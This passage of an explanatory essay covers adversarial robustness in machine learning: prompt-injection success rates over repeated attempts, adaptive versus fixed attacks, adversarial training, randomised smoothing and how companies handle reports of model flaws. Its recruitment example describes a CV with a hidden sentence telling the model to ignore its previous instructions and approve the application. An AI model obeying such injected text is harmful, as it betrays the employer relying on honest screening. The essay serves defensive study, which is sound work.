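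Published results show this pattern. In July 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on 14 scenarios in which it operated a computer, with 200 attack attempts per scenario. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The table compares this result and others, including figures from the news site The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, with the rates the formula gives. The measured rate is lower than the formula's in every row, and the difference tends to grow with the number of attempts.

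| Model and setting | Success per attempt | Attempts | If independent | Measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, mixed tasks | 0.4% | 15 | 6% | 4.8% | Anthropic, September |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed tasks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% | Anthropic, July |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
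| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% | Anthropic, July |

An attacker also gains less by resending the same text than by trying a new one. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports an experiment on a small open model that obeyed injected instructions about half the time. Its responses to different attempts were close to independent, and ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. Resending one prompt ten times would succeed at least once an estimated 93.6% of the time.

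An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In the public competition, successful attacks on several models began to accumulate faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants were reusing a strategy that had worked. But in early experiments for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a model that attacked another model over ten turns and could see which attempts had failed did no better than ten independent first attempts.

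Defenders can also lower an attacker's chance of success, because repeated attempts make the attacker easier to notice. A useful report therefore gives success rates for several numbers of attempts and states whether the attacker could learn from earlier attempts. The rate for a single attempt is not enough to calculate the others.

A long run of failed attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 0.05%, but this bound doesn't apply to other kinds of attempt. Willison (2026), in a blog post about 6,000 failed prompt injections, accepts that training against these attacks seems to make them much harder, but still advises against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

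### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a fixed set of known attacks against it. The results are easy to repeat and compare, but the test doesn't account for attackers who adapt to the defence. If developers trained the defence on the same or similar attacks, a good score mainly shows that it recognises them.

A fixed set can also favour some models over others. Gray Swan maintains a set of 1,804 prompt injections that people wrote during its competitions. Participants tailored their attacks to the models they were targeting, so those models usually do worse on the set, and Anthropic leaves them out of its comparisons. Results also depend on what the set contains. Opus 5's rate for 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks, although the tested system had also changed.

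*BrowseSafe++* compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven models and 1,024 tasks. The original attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. When the attacker could revise each attack up to 63 times, they succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%. Kimi K2 had a lower attack success rate than Claude Sonnet 5 on the original attacks (0.59% compared with 2.05%), but it had the highest rate of all seven models on the revised attacks, while Sonnet 5 had the lowest.

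Part of this rise could come simply from making more attempts. But for Kimi K2, 64 independent attempts, each with a 0.59% chance of success, would succeed on only about 32% of tasks. The measured rate is 95.41%, so most of the rise must come from the revisions. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 73%, more than twice the measured rate, so repetition alone might explain the result.

The best-known evidence against fixed tests comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested 12 language-model defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. It used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. These succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. One defence let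 through 2% of attacks in a fixed test but 96% of the adaptive ones.

These figures measure how well determined attackers can do. The researchers put no tight limit on computing power and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. They also followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so their results can't be used to rank the 12 defences. An ordinary criminal might succeed much less often against any of them. But the developers had presented their defences as robust, and near-zero success rates for old attacks were poor evidence for that.

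Adaptive tests have the same limit as other tests. Nasr and colleagues conclude that experiments can never prove a defence robust and can at most fail to break it. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected group of scenarios, an automated attacker succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together broke every scenario. A tester who used only the automated attacker would have counted 31% of those scenarios as robust.

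### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers define security against all attackers within a computing limit, including attackers whose methods nobody has thought of yet. In a typical definition, a scheme with a key of n bits is secure if, for every attacker A whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n,

Pr[A breaks the scheme] ≤ ε(n)

where ε(n) shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c. Repeating the attack a feasible number of times then barely helps. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If guessing is the best available attack, someone who makes a trillion guesses a second for a century has a chance of about one in 10¹⁷ of finding it. With a success rate of 1% per attempt, an attacker needs only 69 independent attempts for an even chance.

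The definition of robust risk is just as sweeping, because it takes the maximum over every x′ in B(x), including alterations that no attacker could find with a realistic amount of computing. The two fields differ mainly in their evidence that a system meets the definition. Cryptographers can often prove that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. That belief may be wrong, but it gives researchers one clear assumption to test. Developers of large learned models usually have no such argument and rely on the failure of the attacks they have tried. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take too much computing, but they do not count a defence that a cluster of ordinary AI chips could break in a day.

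Cryptography also has a precise criterion for a successful attack, since a guessed key either decrypts the message or doesn't. For a language model, testers have to judge whether an answer is harmful or whether an agent followed the attacker's instructions. They often leave this to another model, which can make mistakes or be fooled. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

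## Is robustness a separate security objective or a part of integrity?

Whether robustness is a separate security objective or a part of integrity depends mainly on what integrity means. If integrity means that nobody has changed data or programs without permission, robustness is separate, because an attacker can fool a model without changing either. If it means that the system gives the results its owner intended, robustness to attackers is part of it. The best-known frameworks for attacks on machine learning use the wider meaning. Other researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to every kind of attack, or treat it as a form of reliability that only partly concerns security. Testers can measure robustness without settling the question, but the choice affects which failures an organisation treats as security failures and who has to deal with them.

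### Unaltered parts and intended results

In conventional security, an engineer can check a file's integrity with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it. The engineer stores the hash H of the approved file and later tests whether

H(current file) = H(approved file)

If the two hashes match, the file is almost certainly the approved one. Vassilev and colleagues recommend this check for training data downloaded from the web. Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. A developer who compares hashes will detect the change.

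Robustness on an input x is a different condition:

f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x)

Robustness depends on the correct answer y, whereas a hash check does not, so a system can have robustness without integrity or integrity without robustness. When the password thief's edited program got past the malware detector, every file on the vendor's server still matched its hash, but the verdict was wrong. Conversely, an intruder might change a few of the model's parameters by amounts too small to affect any verdict. The vendor would then have lost integrity in the conventional sense, although the detector would work as well as before.

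Retraining makes the hash less informative. The vendor approves a new model every month and records its hash, so a matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the model since that month's approval. The hash will still match if the model learned from poisoned examples that the vendor failed to notice.

### The case for the classic objectives

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) presents an early framework for classifying attacks by whether the attacker influences the training or only probes the model, how specific the target is, and which security objective the attack violates. Its main example is an intrusion detection system, which learns to tell normal network traffic from break-ins. An integrity attack gets intrusions classified as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors, both missed intrusions and false alarms, that the system becomes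 unusable. For instance, an attacker might train it to reject so many legitimate web connections that the administrator turns it off.

Barreno and colleagues used "robustness" for a type of defence against poisoning, not for an objective. Their proposed defence adds a penalty to the usual training loss, so that training minimises

Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · J(f)

Here J(f) is larger for more complicated models, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A high λ makes it harder for an attacker to distort the model with a few strange examples, but it also makes the model less able to learn from legitimate ones.

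Ten years later, in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) applied all three classic objectives to machine learning and added privacy. They define an attack on integrity as one that makes a model produce outputs the attacker chooses, for example by making a car misread a traffic sign and accelerate. They also observe that accuracy and most other measures of a model's performance are about integrity. In that sense, even a mistake that no attacker caused reduces integrity, so the term covers far more than unauthorised changes.

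*Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US research organisation MITRE, gives the clearest reason to keep the old list. Winder and colleagues argue that attacks on machine learning are new but their consequences are not. They matched attacks on models to the consequences listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Poisoning corresponds to modifying data, and extracting information about a model to reading data. "Sponge" attacks, whose inputs make a model use far more time or energy than usual, correspond to exhausting a system's resources. Evasion corresponds to hiding activities. They give a real example of the password thief's method, in which researchers added text strings to malware and Cylance, a commercial detector, missed it. A security team that already assesses risks by their consequences would need no new category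 for any of these attacks.

This approach is still in use. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), a specification from a European standards body, lists attackers' goals as violations of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A companion report, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement*, discusses the stages of a system's life, including upgrades, under the same three headings and puts unintentional factors such as bias in a separate chapter.

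The frameworks differ on how to separate integrity from availability. If an attacker poisons a detector until its verdicts are worthless, Barreno and colleagues would call this an availability attack, because nobody can use the system any more. Winder and colleagues put unreliable operation after poisoning under integrity, and reserve availability for models that run too slowly or not at all. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of attack are closely related, and that availability is ill defined for a model considered apart from the system around it. Anyone can tell a changed account number in a payroll database from an unreachable server, but two organisations could record the same attack on a learned model under different objectives.

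### Robustness as resistance to attack

Vassilev and colleagues also start from the classic objectives, sorting attacks into availability breakdowns, integrity violations and privacy compromises, but they add misuse for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). They use "privacy" instead of the conventional "confidentiality" because researchers in the field use it for leaks of both training data and information about the model. They define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and do what the attacker wants.

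Misuse means getting around restrictions the owner has placed on a system, for example by persuading a chatbot to give dangerous instructions. The attacker may be an ordinary user who is authorized to send requests. Since the owner did not intend the system to give such an answer, the answer arguably also violates integrity as the taxonomy defines it. The separate category seems to reflect the type of harm, which often falls on outsiders rather than on the system's owner or users.

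Robustness is not on this list. Vassilev and colleagues use the word to mean the ability to withstand all such security and privacy attacks. An umbrella term is useful because one attack technique can serve several goals. Their index puts prompt injection under all four categories for generative AI, since an attacker can use it to disrupt an assistant, falsify its answers, extract private data or bypass its restrictions. A developer who trains a model to ignore injected instructions reduces all four risks, so dividing that work among four objectives would be artificial.

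*Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) defines robustness as resilience to malicious attacks on a system's integrity, availability and confidentiality. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues similarly used "secure learning" for algorithms that perform well under adversarial conditions. Under Xiong and colleagues' definition, robustness can't be a fourth objective, because a system is robust when it still meets the other three under attack.

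The drawback is that "robustness" then means little more than "security". McDaniel, who had co-written the 2016 framework, and Koushanfar (2023) were still calling on researchers to define robustness rigorously "in a security context". Their *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0* is a ten-year research vision prepared for the US National Science Foundation, and it draws on a workshop with 87 participants. Its own short definition is that no adversary has manipulated or tampered with the data collection, the training or the predictions. This is closer to the conventional meaning of integrity than to the robust accuracy that testers measure.

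### Robustness as reliability

Software engineers use the word without reference to an attacker. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, start from a standard engineering glossary that defines robustness as how well a system works when it receives invalid inputs or operates under stressful conditions. They measure it for learned systems as

r = E(S) − E(δ(S))

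where E(S) is the probability that the system S gives the right answer, and δ(S) is the same system after a disturbance to its data, code or software framework. A smaller r means a more robust system. For the model in the earlier example, with a standard accuracy of 95% and a measured robust accuracy of 60%, r would be 0.35 if the tester's alterations are the disturbance. A model that is right half the time, disturbed or not, has an r of 0. It has lost nothing under disturbance, but few people would want to use it.

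Zhang and colleagues therefore treat correctness and security as requirements separate from robustness. They define security as resilience to harm from manipulating or illegally accessing a system's components. A model with low robustness may be easier to attack, but they stress that this is only one cause of insecurity, and model theft is another.

There is also a mathematical reason to treat attacks and accidents together. Machine-learning theory usually assumes that the data a model receives in use have the same distribution as its training data. Papernot and colleagues describe most attacks as deliberate changes to one of these sets of data that make the two distributions differ. Drift also makes them differ, and they include robustness to it among the goals of defence, even though they built their framework on the classic objectives. But good performance under drift is weak evidence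 of robustness to attack, because attackers look for the worst case.

Some official texts list robustness beside the classic security objectives. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of AI cybersecurity. The narrow sense covers attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system's components, data and processes. The broad sense adds robustness, accuracy, data quality, human oversight and several other features of trustworthy AI. This makes robustness one of many properties that support security, not a fourth security objective. The report does not apply this distinction strictly, since it elsewhere names "lack of robustness" as part of AI cybersecurity.

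Vassilev and colleagues take their concepts from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which likewise treats security, robustness and resilience as attributes of trustworthy AI. They add that robustness to attacks may matter outside security, for instance in AI safety, and leave its exact relation to the other attributes for future work.

### Three failures and who would deal with them

The table shows how each view classifies three failures. The team assignments are plausible for a company whose security staff and machine-learning engineers work separately.

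| Failure | Classic objectives | Robustness as resistance to attack | Robustness as reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a road sign and a car misreads it | Integrity failure: security team | Robustness and security failure: security team | Robustness failure, and a security failure because it was deliberate: engineers, with the security team |
| A detector decays through drift, with no attacker | Not a security failure: engineers | Not a security failure: engineers | Robustness failure but not a security failure: engineers |
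| Someone steals a model | Confidentiality failure: security team | Robustness and security failure: security team | Security failure but not a robustness failure: security team |

On every view, the altered sign is a security failure, even though a conventional integrity check would find nothing wrong, because the camera records the sign accurately and nobody has touched the car's software. The views differ when snow covers part of the sign, or when nobody knows whether its stickers are a prank or an attack. The engineers would need to improve the model in much the same way in each case, but a company that counts only attacks as security failures would first have to determine the motive. It would do better to make the engineers responsible for the model's errors regardless of cause, and have the security team work out which alterations a determined attacker would try.

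Drift causes the opposite problem, because it can do as much damage as an attack without counting as one. Suppose honest developers adopt a new compression tool and the malware detector starts flagging their programs. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such failures from their taxonomy because no adversary is involved. But if the false alarms lead customers to switch the detector off, the result is the same as in the availability attack that Barreno and colleagues describe. Conventional security is broader, since the 2004 NIST standard defines a loss of availability by its effect, whatever the cause. A detector that has drifted may also let malware through. The security team therefore has good reason to monitor drift even if the engineers do the retraining.

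The stolen model is a security failure on all three views, but which team should handle it depends on how the model was stolen. If a thief copied the parameters from a server, the company has a traditional access-control problem. If the thief instead sent the model many inputs and trained a copy on its answers, which requires no break-in, engineers may have to limit how much detail the answers give. The 2006 framework has no category for either kind of theft because its table of attacks covers only integrity and availability.

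The original model still answers as it did before the theft, so its robustness in the usual sense is intact. But Papernot and colleagues point out that attackers can test inputs on a substitute model before sending them to the real one. The thief can search for evasions in private, with no limit on attempts and no risk of detection. Robustness tests that assumed an attacker with few attempts and little knowledge no longer match the threat, and the engineers will know to repeat them only if the security team reports the theft.

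Standards bodies divide the work in a similar way. Bezombes and colleagues describe two European committees: a cybersecurity committee that handles the narrow sense and an AI committee that handles the broad sense. They warn that the two may deal with trustworthiness separately, for example in the rules for checking whether a product complies. The subjects already overlap in *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard linked to the EU's AI Act. It is classed as IT security and covers poisoning and adversarial examples as well as attacks on confidentiality, although the Act names robustness and cybersecurity separately.

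## Why can a weakness in a model not be fixed like a software bug?

A programmer who finds the cause of a software bug can often remove it by changing a few lines, and can then explain why no input will trigger it again. The developer of a learned model usually has no faulty line to change. More training can make an attack succeed less often, but rarely gives the developer reason to believe that every variation of the attack will fail. SQL injection and prompt injection illustrate this difference.

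### SQL injection, from report to patch

The payroll form that ran database commands typed in place of an account number was open to SQL injection. SQL is the standard language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose the payroll program builds its command by putting whatever an employee types between two quotation marks:

`UPDATE staff SET account = '...' WHERE id = 71`

An employee who types `12345678` changes their own account number, as the vendor intended. An employee who types `12345678', salary = '9000` produces a different command:

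`UPDATE staff SET account = '12345678', salary = '9000' WHERE id = 71`

The extra quotation mark ends the account number early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command and changes the salary too.

A security researcher who notices this can report it under the vendor's disclosure policy, which explains how to report flaws and which kinds the vendor accepts. The vendor's programmers type the same text, see the salary change and trace the problem to the line that builds the command. They replace it with a parameterised query:

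`UPDATE staff SET account = ? WHERE id = ?`

The program now uses a parameterised query, which sends the command and the typed text separately. The database works out what the command does before it handles the text, so it treats all of the text, including the quotation mark, as an account number. The programmers look for other places where the program builds commands the old way, release a patch and publish a notice with a CVE number, which identifies the vulnerability in a public catalogue. Checking that the text is a valid account number would also have stopped this attack, but a parameterised query works even for fields such as surnames, where a quotation mark may be legitimate.

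As long as the database software works correctly, nothing a user types can become part of the command, so the programmers don't need to test every possible input.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. He writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare in websites, because a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. Victims included Sony Pictures and LinkedIn, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

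Cisco Talos' *Patch, Track, Repeat* attributes roughly 10,000 of the 48,196 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025 to SQL injection and two other long-familiar types of flaw, so calling such flaws "rare" may be too optimistic for software as a whole. SQL injection has a complete remedy, but programmers still have to use it.

### Why prompt injection has no such remedy

David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. The software gives the model an instruction to judge whether a CV meets the requirements, followed by the CV. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. As in the payroll form, the attacker has supplied data that the system treats as a command.

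The developer would like an equivalent of the question mark in the parameterised query, a place for text that the model cannot treat as an instruction. Current language models have no such place. The instruction and the CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model computes

P(next token | instruction, CV)

Both texts are part of the model's input. Developers can put labels around the CV to mark it as data, and this helps, but the labels are also tokens. Their effect depends on what the model has learned about such labels, whereas the database separates commands from text without relying on learning.

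Developers can prevent SQL injection completely, but David C concludes that they may never be able to do the same for prompt injection. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to avoid language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

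He describes three current lines of defence: detecting injected instructions, training models to prioritise the developer's instructions, and marking which text is data. He is most sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always reword an instruction. Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 published defences they tested, which supports his scepticism.

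The argument is convincing for today's models, but it concerns their design and does not rule out a learned system that keeps instructions and data apart. Such a model might process the two through separate channels, but the recruiter's system would still be less safe than the payroll form. A parameterised query works because the database can store an account number without interpreting it, while the recruiter wants the model to interpret the CV and let it affect the score. A candidate could therefore still mislead the model with well-chosen claims that contain no instructions.

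### Adversarial training

For classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues identify three kinds of defence against evasion that have held up under strong attacks: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Adversarial training is the most common. It applies the definition of robust risk directly, by searching for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max { ℓ(f(x′), y) : x′ ∈ B(x) } ]

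The developer attacks the model during training and trains it to answer correctly despite the attacks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, did this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as "horse" and "truck". For each picture, the training program first changes the colour values at random, each by no more than the allowed 8 steps. It then calculates the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss, and moves every value 2 steps in the direction that increases it. The program moves any value that is now more than 8 steps from the original back to the limit. After ten rounds of these moves, it adjusts the parameters so that the model does better on the altered picture.

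The gradient matters because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a model's score for "horse" is a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values, and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. Changing each value by 8/255 in a random direction would typically move the score by about 0.17. Choosing each direction to lower the score would reduce it by about 9.6, or 55 times as much. A model can therefore withstand random noise and still fail against an attacker who makes changes of the same size.

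Some defences appeared to work only because they interfered with the calculation of the gradient. The model still made the same errors, but the standard attack could no longer find them. Vassilev and colleagues recount that other researchers got around several of these defences by substituting an approximate gradient.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, each training step with the ten-round attack takes about nine times as much as an ordinary one. Their best model needed 300 million artificial pictures and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach a robust accuracy of 74%.

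Researchers usually compare models' robustness on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a fixed group of four attacks and also accepts results from adaptive ones. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that robust accuracy on the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 test rose from 44% to 71% in six years. By July 2026, the top model had a standard accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The attacks thus made the model misclassify about one in five of the pictures it had classified correctly. On ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied pictures, the top model had a standard accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12%, although the attacker could change each pixel value only half as much as on CIFAR-10. The newest entry on the leaderboard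 dated from 2024, so these scores may understate what developers could achieve now.

More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes and fitted a curve to their results. The curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many as their best model needed. They also asked people to classify altered pictures that had fooled this model, and estimated that human accuracy on the attacked test would also be about 90%. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. The human study was small, but it suggests that 100% is the wrong target for this test.

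These results are for a perturbation set that a short formula can define. Prompt injection has no such formula, so developers train on attacks they have collected or generated. The maximum is then taken over only that sample, and the model may have learned nothing about other attacks.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead of a test score. Vassilev et al. credit Lecuyer et al. with the idea and Cohen et al. with improving it. To classify a picture, the developer makes many copies of it, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer.

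The noise on each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the model gives its most common answer with probability p, and p is above one half, no attacker can change the final verdict with an alteration shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

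The formula works because the noise blurs the difference between the original picture and the altered one. Many of the noisy copies of one could equally have come from the other, so the model's answers to the two sets of copies can't differ too much. An alteration of length d can lower the probability of the most common answer to no less than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

In the example, an alteration of length 1 could lower the probability from 99% to about 63% at worst, so the verdict would stay the same. At length 1.16, the probability could fall to 50% and the verdict might change. This guarantee holds for any model and any attack method, including ones not yet invented. It is the closest equivalent in machine learning to the programmers' argument about the payroll form.

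The guarantee covers much less, however. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who changes just two of a picture's 3,072 values from 0 to 1 makes an alteration of length 1.41, which is outside the guarantee. Changing every value by the 8 steps used in the standard test gives a length of about 1.74, which is also outside it. A sticker on a road sign would usually be far outside it. Distance of this kind means little for malware, because random noise would stop most programs from running and an attacker can add any amount of harmless text. Defenders would need a different kind of noise and a guarantee that measures changes differently.

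The guarantee also covers only whether the prediction stays the same. If the model confidently classifies a truck as a horse, the formula certifies "horse". Some inputs get no useful guarantee because the model's predictions for the noisy copies vary too much. A larger σ extends the radius if p stays the same, but it also hides more of the picture, so p usually falls.

In practice the developer has to estimate p from a sample, which takes more computation and adds a small chance of error. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, the developer must run the model at least 688 times on one picture, even if every run gives the same answer. After retraining, the developer has to repeat the calculation for every input, because the new model may have a different p.

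Formal verification avoids sampling by proving that a network's output stays the same throughout B(x). Vassilev and colleagues consider it promising but limited by the computation it needs, the size of the networks it can handle and the kinds of arithmetic it supports. Similar proofs for ordinary software are so expensive that industries such as avionics use them mostly where regulations require them. A supplier that changes its model often would have to keep paying for new proofs.

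### The cost in accuracy

Robust models usually make more mistakes than ordinary models on unaltered inputs. Papers on robust models rarely show how many more, because they tend to compare robust models with one another. Bunzel compared all 186 models in four RobustBench rankings with ordinary models. The robust models were less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the ranking. The range was 4.0 to 14.0 points when only models with exactly the same design were compared.

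The most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered pictures, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model, although some of the difference comes from the models' designs and training data. Vassilev and colleagues warn that training for robustness can also make a system less fair.

Researchers disagree about whether making a model more robust must make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues that found the conflict to be inherent. Such a conflict could arise in a malware detector. Suppose one feature, whether a program reads saved passwords, classifies 95% of files correctly, and a thief can't change it without giving up the theft. A hundred other features, such as text strings, together classify 99% correctly, but the thief can change all of them. A detector that relies on the hundred features is more accurate until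 somebody attacks it. A detector that relies only on the first feature is robust, but it makes five times as many errors on ordinary files.

Other researchers argue that better training, or a better definition of robustness, could remove the conflict between robustness and standard accuracy. The accuracy gap has narrowed. The average standard accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for models published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024, while the best ordinary model improved only from 87.54% to 91.00%. One robust ImageNet model beat the ordinary model of the same design by 0.39 points, though some of Bunzel's baselines used older training methods that developers have since improved.

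The definition probably also explains part of the loss of accuracy. If the standard test includes altered pictures that no longer fit their labels, as Bartoldson and colleagues found, adversarial training penalises the model for sensible answers to them. But the trade-off in the malware example doesn't depend on faulty labels. When the features that help most on ordinary inputs are also easy for an attacker to change, developers will have to give up some accuracy for robustness.

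### What theory rules out

Robust classification, which means classifying attacks correctly, is hard, so developers might try to detect attacks and reject them instead. Vassilev and colleagues, citing Tramèr, describe the two tasks as equivalent. Suppose a detector accepts all unaltered inputs and rejects every alteration of up to distance ε that would fool the model. If an attacker alters an input by at most ε/2, a search of everything within ε/2 of the altered input will find an input that the detector accepts, because the unaltered original lies in that range. Every accepted input in the range is within ε of the original, so the model classifies it correctly, and the model's answer for it is also the right answer for the altered input.

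A detector that works up to distance ε can therefore serve as a classifier that is robust up to ε/2. The conversion relies on a search that could take an impossible amount of computing, so the argument doesn't rule out a practical detector. But anyone who claims to have a near-perfect detector is also claiming to have solved, in principle, robust classification, where the leading models still fail about a quarter of the time. Detectors have also failed in practice, and Carlini and Wagner found ways past ten published detection methods.

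Attackers also use inputs unlike those in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that such inputs cannot be detected reliably when they overlap with familiar ones. This overlap is likely when malware closely resembles harmless software.

Researchers have also reported two impossibility results for language models. The first is that no model-based detector can block every forbidden output. For example, a filter is unlikely to catch an answer written in a cipher that only the user can decode. The second is that if training lowers the probability of an unwanted behaviour without reducing it to zero, some prompt will still trigger it.

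The assumptions behind these results limit what follows from them. The second result, as Vassilev and colleagues state it, shows that a suitable prompt exists, but gives no bound on its length or on the time an attacker would need to find it. Developers also cannot estimate that time the way cryptographers can estimate how long it would take to guess a key. Conventional security has impossibility results too. Computer scientists showed in the 1980s that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it is a virus, but antivirus software is still useful. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing models with attacks before release, because this can make a successful attack too difficult for many attackers, but they advise organisations not to rely on testing alone when the stakes are high.

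### Reporting a flaw in a model

Suppose a researcher reports the hidden sentence in the CV to the company that makes the recruitment assistant. Its engineers try the sentence 100 times, and it works 30 times. They have no line of code to correct, so they add the sentence and several hundred variations to the training data and train the model further. The attack now works twice in 100 attempts. The engineers can't say how the model will respond to wordings they didn't collect. The training may also have changed how the model handles honest CVs, so they have to repeat their other tests. It is unclear whether they should tell the researcher that they have fixed the flaw.

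Many companies have not decided how to handle such reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these, 36% offered no way to report any vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Where policies addressed AI flaws, they accepted reports of stolen models 90% of the time, adversarial examples 80% and prompt injection 71%, but jailbreaks only 27%.

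Companies were thus most willing to accept reports of flaws that resemble conventional security failures. This policy is defensible if one classifies attacks by their consequences, as Winder and colleagues do. But a valid report does not always lead to a repair. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers told several companies that a single invisible character could disrupt their language software, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

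Security teams may need to change how they record model flaws. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends recording an unfixable weakness, such as prompt injection, as a general class, and each working attack as a separate vulnerability within it. A company can then close the report about the CV without implying that it has solved prompt injection. The paper also suggests allowing more time before researchers publish details. But waiting helps only if the company can use the time, and attackers may discover the same wording on their own.

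### Conventional software has unfixable flaws too

Sinha and colleagues call many AI flaws "unpatchable", but point out that conventional security has some too. Spectre is a class of weaknesses in modern processors, which can leak secrets when they do work in advance to save time. Manufacturers and programmers have blocked particular attacks, but nobody has a general fix. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic, is insecure by design and too widely used to replace. In both cases, defenders block known attacks, make new ones harder and add other layers of protection, much as they do for language models.

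Even where patches are possible, programmers and customers are struggling to keep up. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November. A second count was 97,664, about double the 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the vulnerabilities, so customers don't have to treat all of them as urgent. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises security teams to prioritize flaws by whether attackers are using them, which of the teams' own systems are exposed and what a breach would cost.

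A patch can also help attackers, because the readable record that makes a software change easy to review also exposes the flaw. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find it, then attack customers who have not yet installed the update. Google researchers say attackers are getting better at using AI for this (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter or change the system prompt in one place, potentially within days of a report, and every customer gets the new defence at once without installing anything. The developer of an open-weight model can't update everyone this way, because it can't recall or change copies that people have already downloaded. The quickest defences are also often the narrowest, so a filter that blocks the candidate's hidden sentence may miss a paraphrase. Retraining is slower and can affect every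 other answer the model gives.

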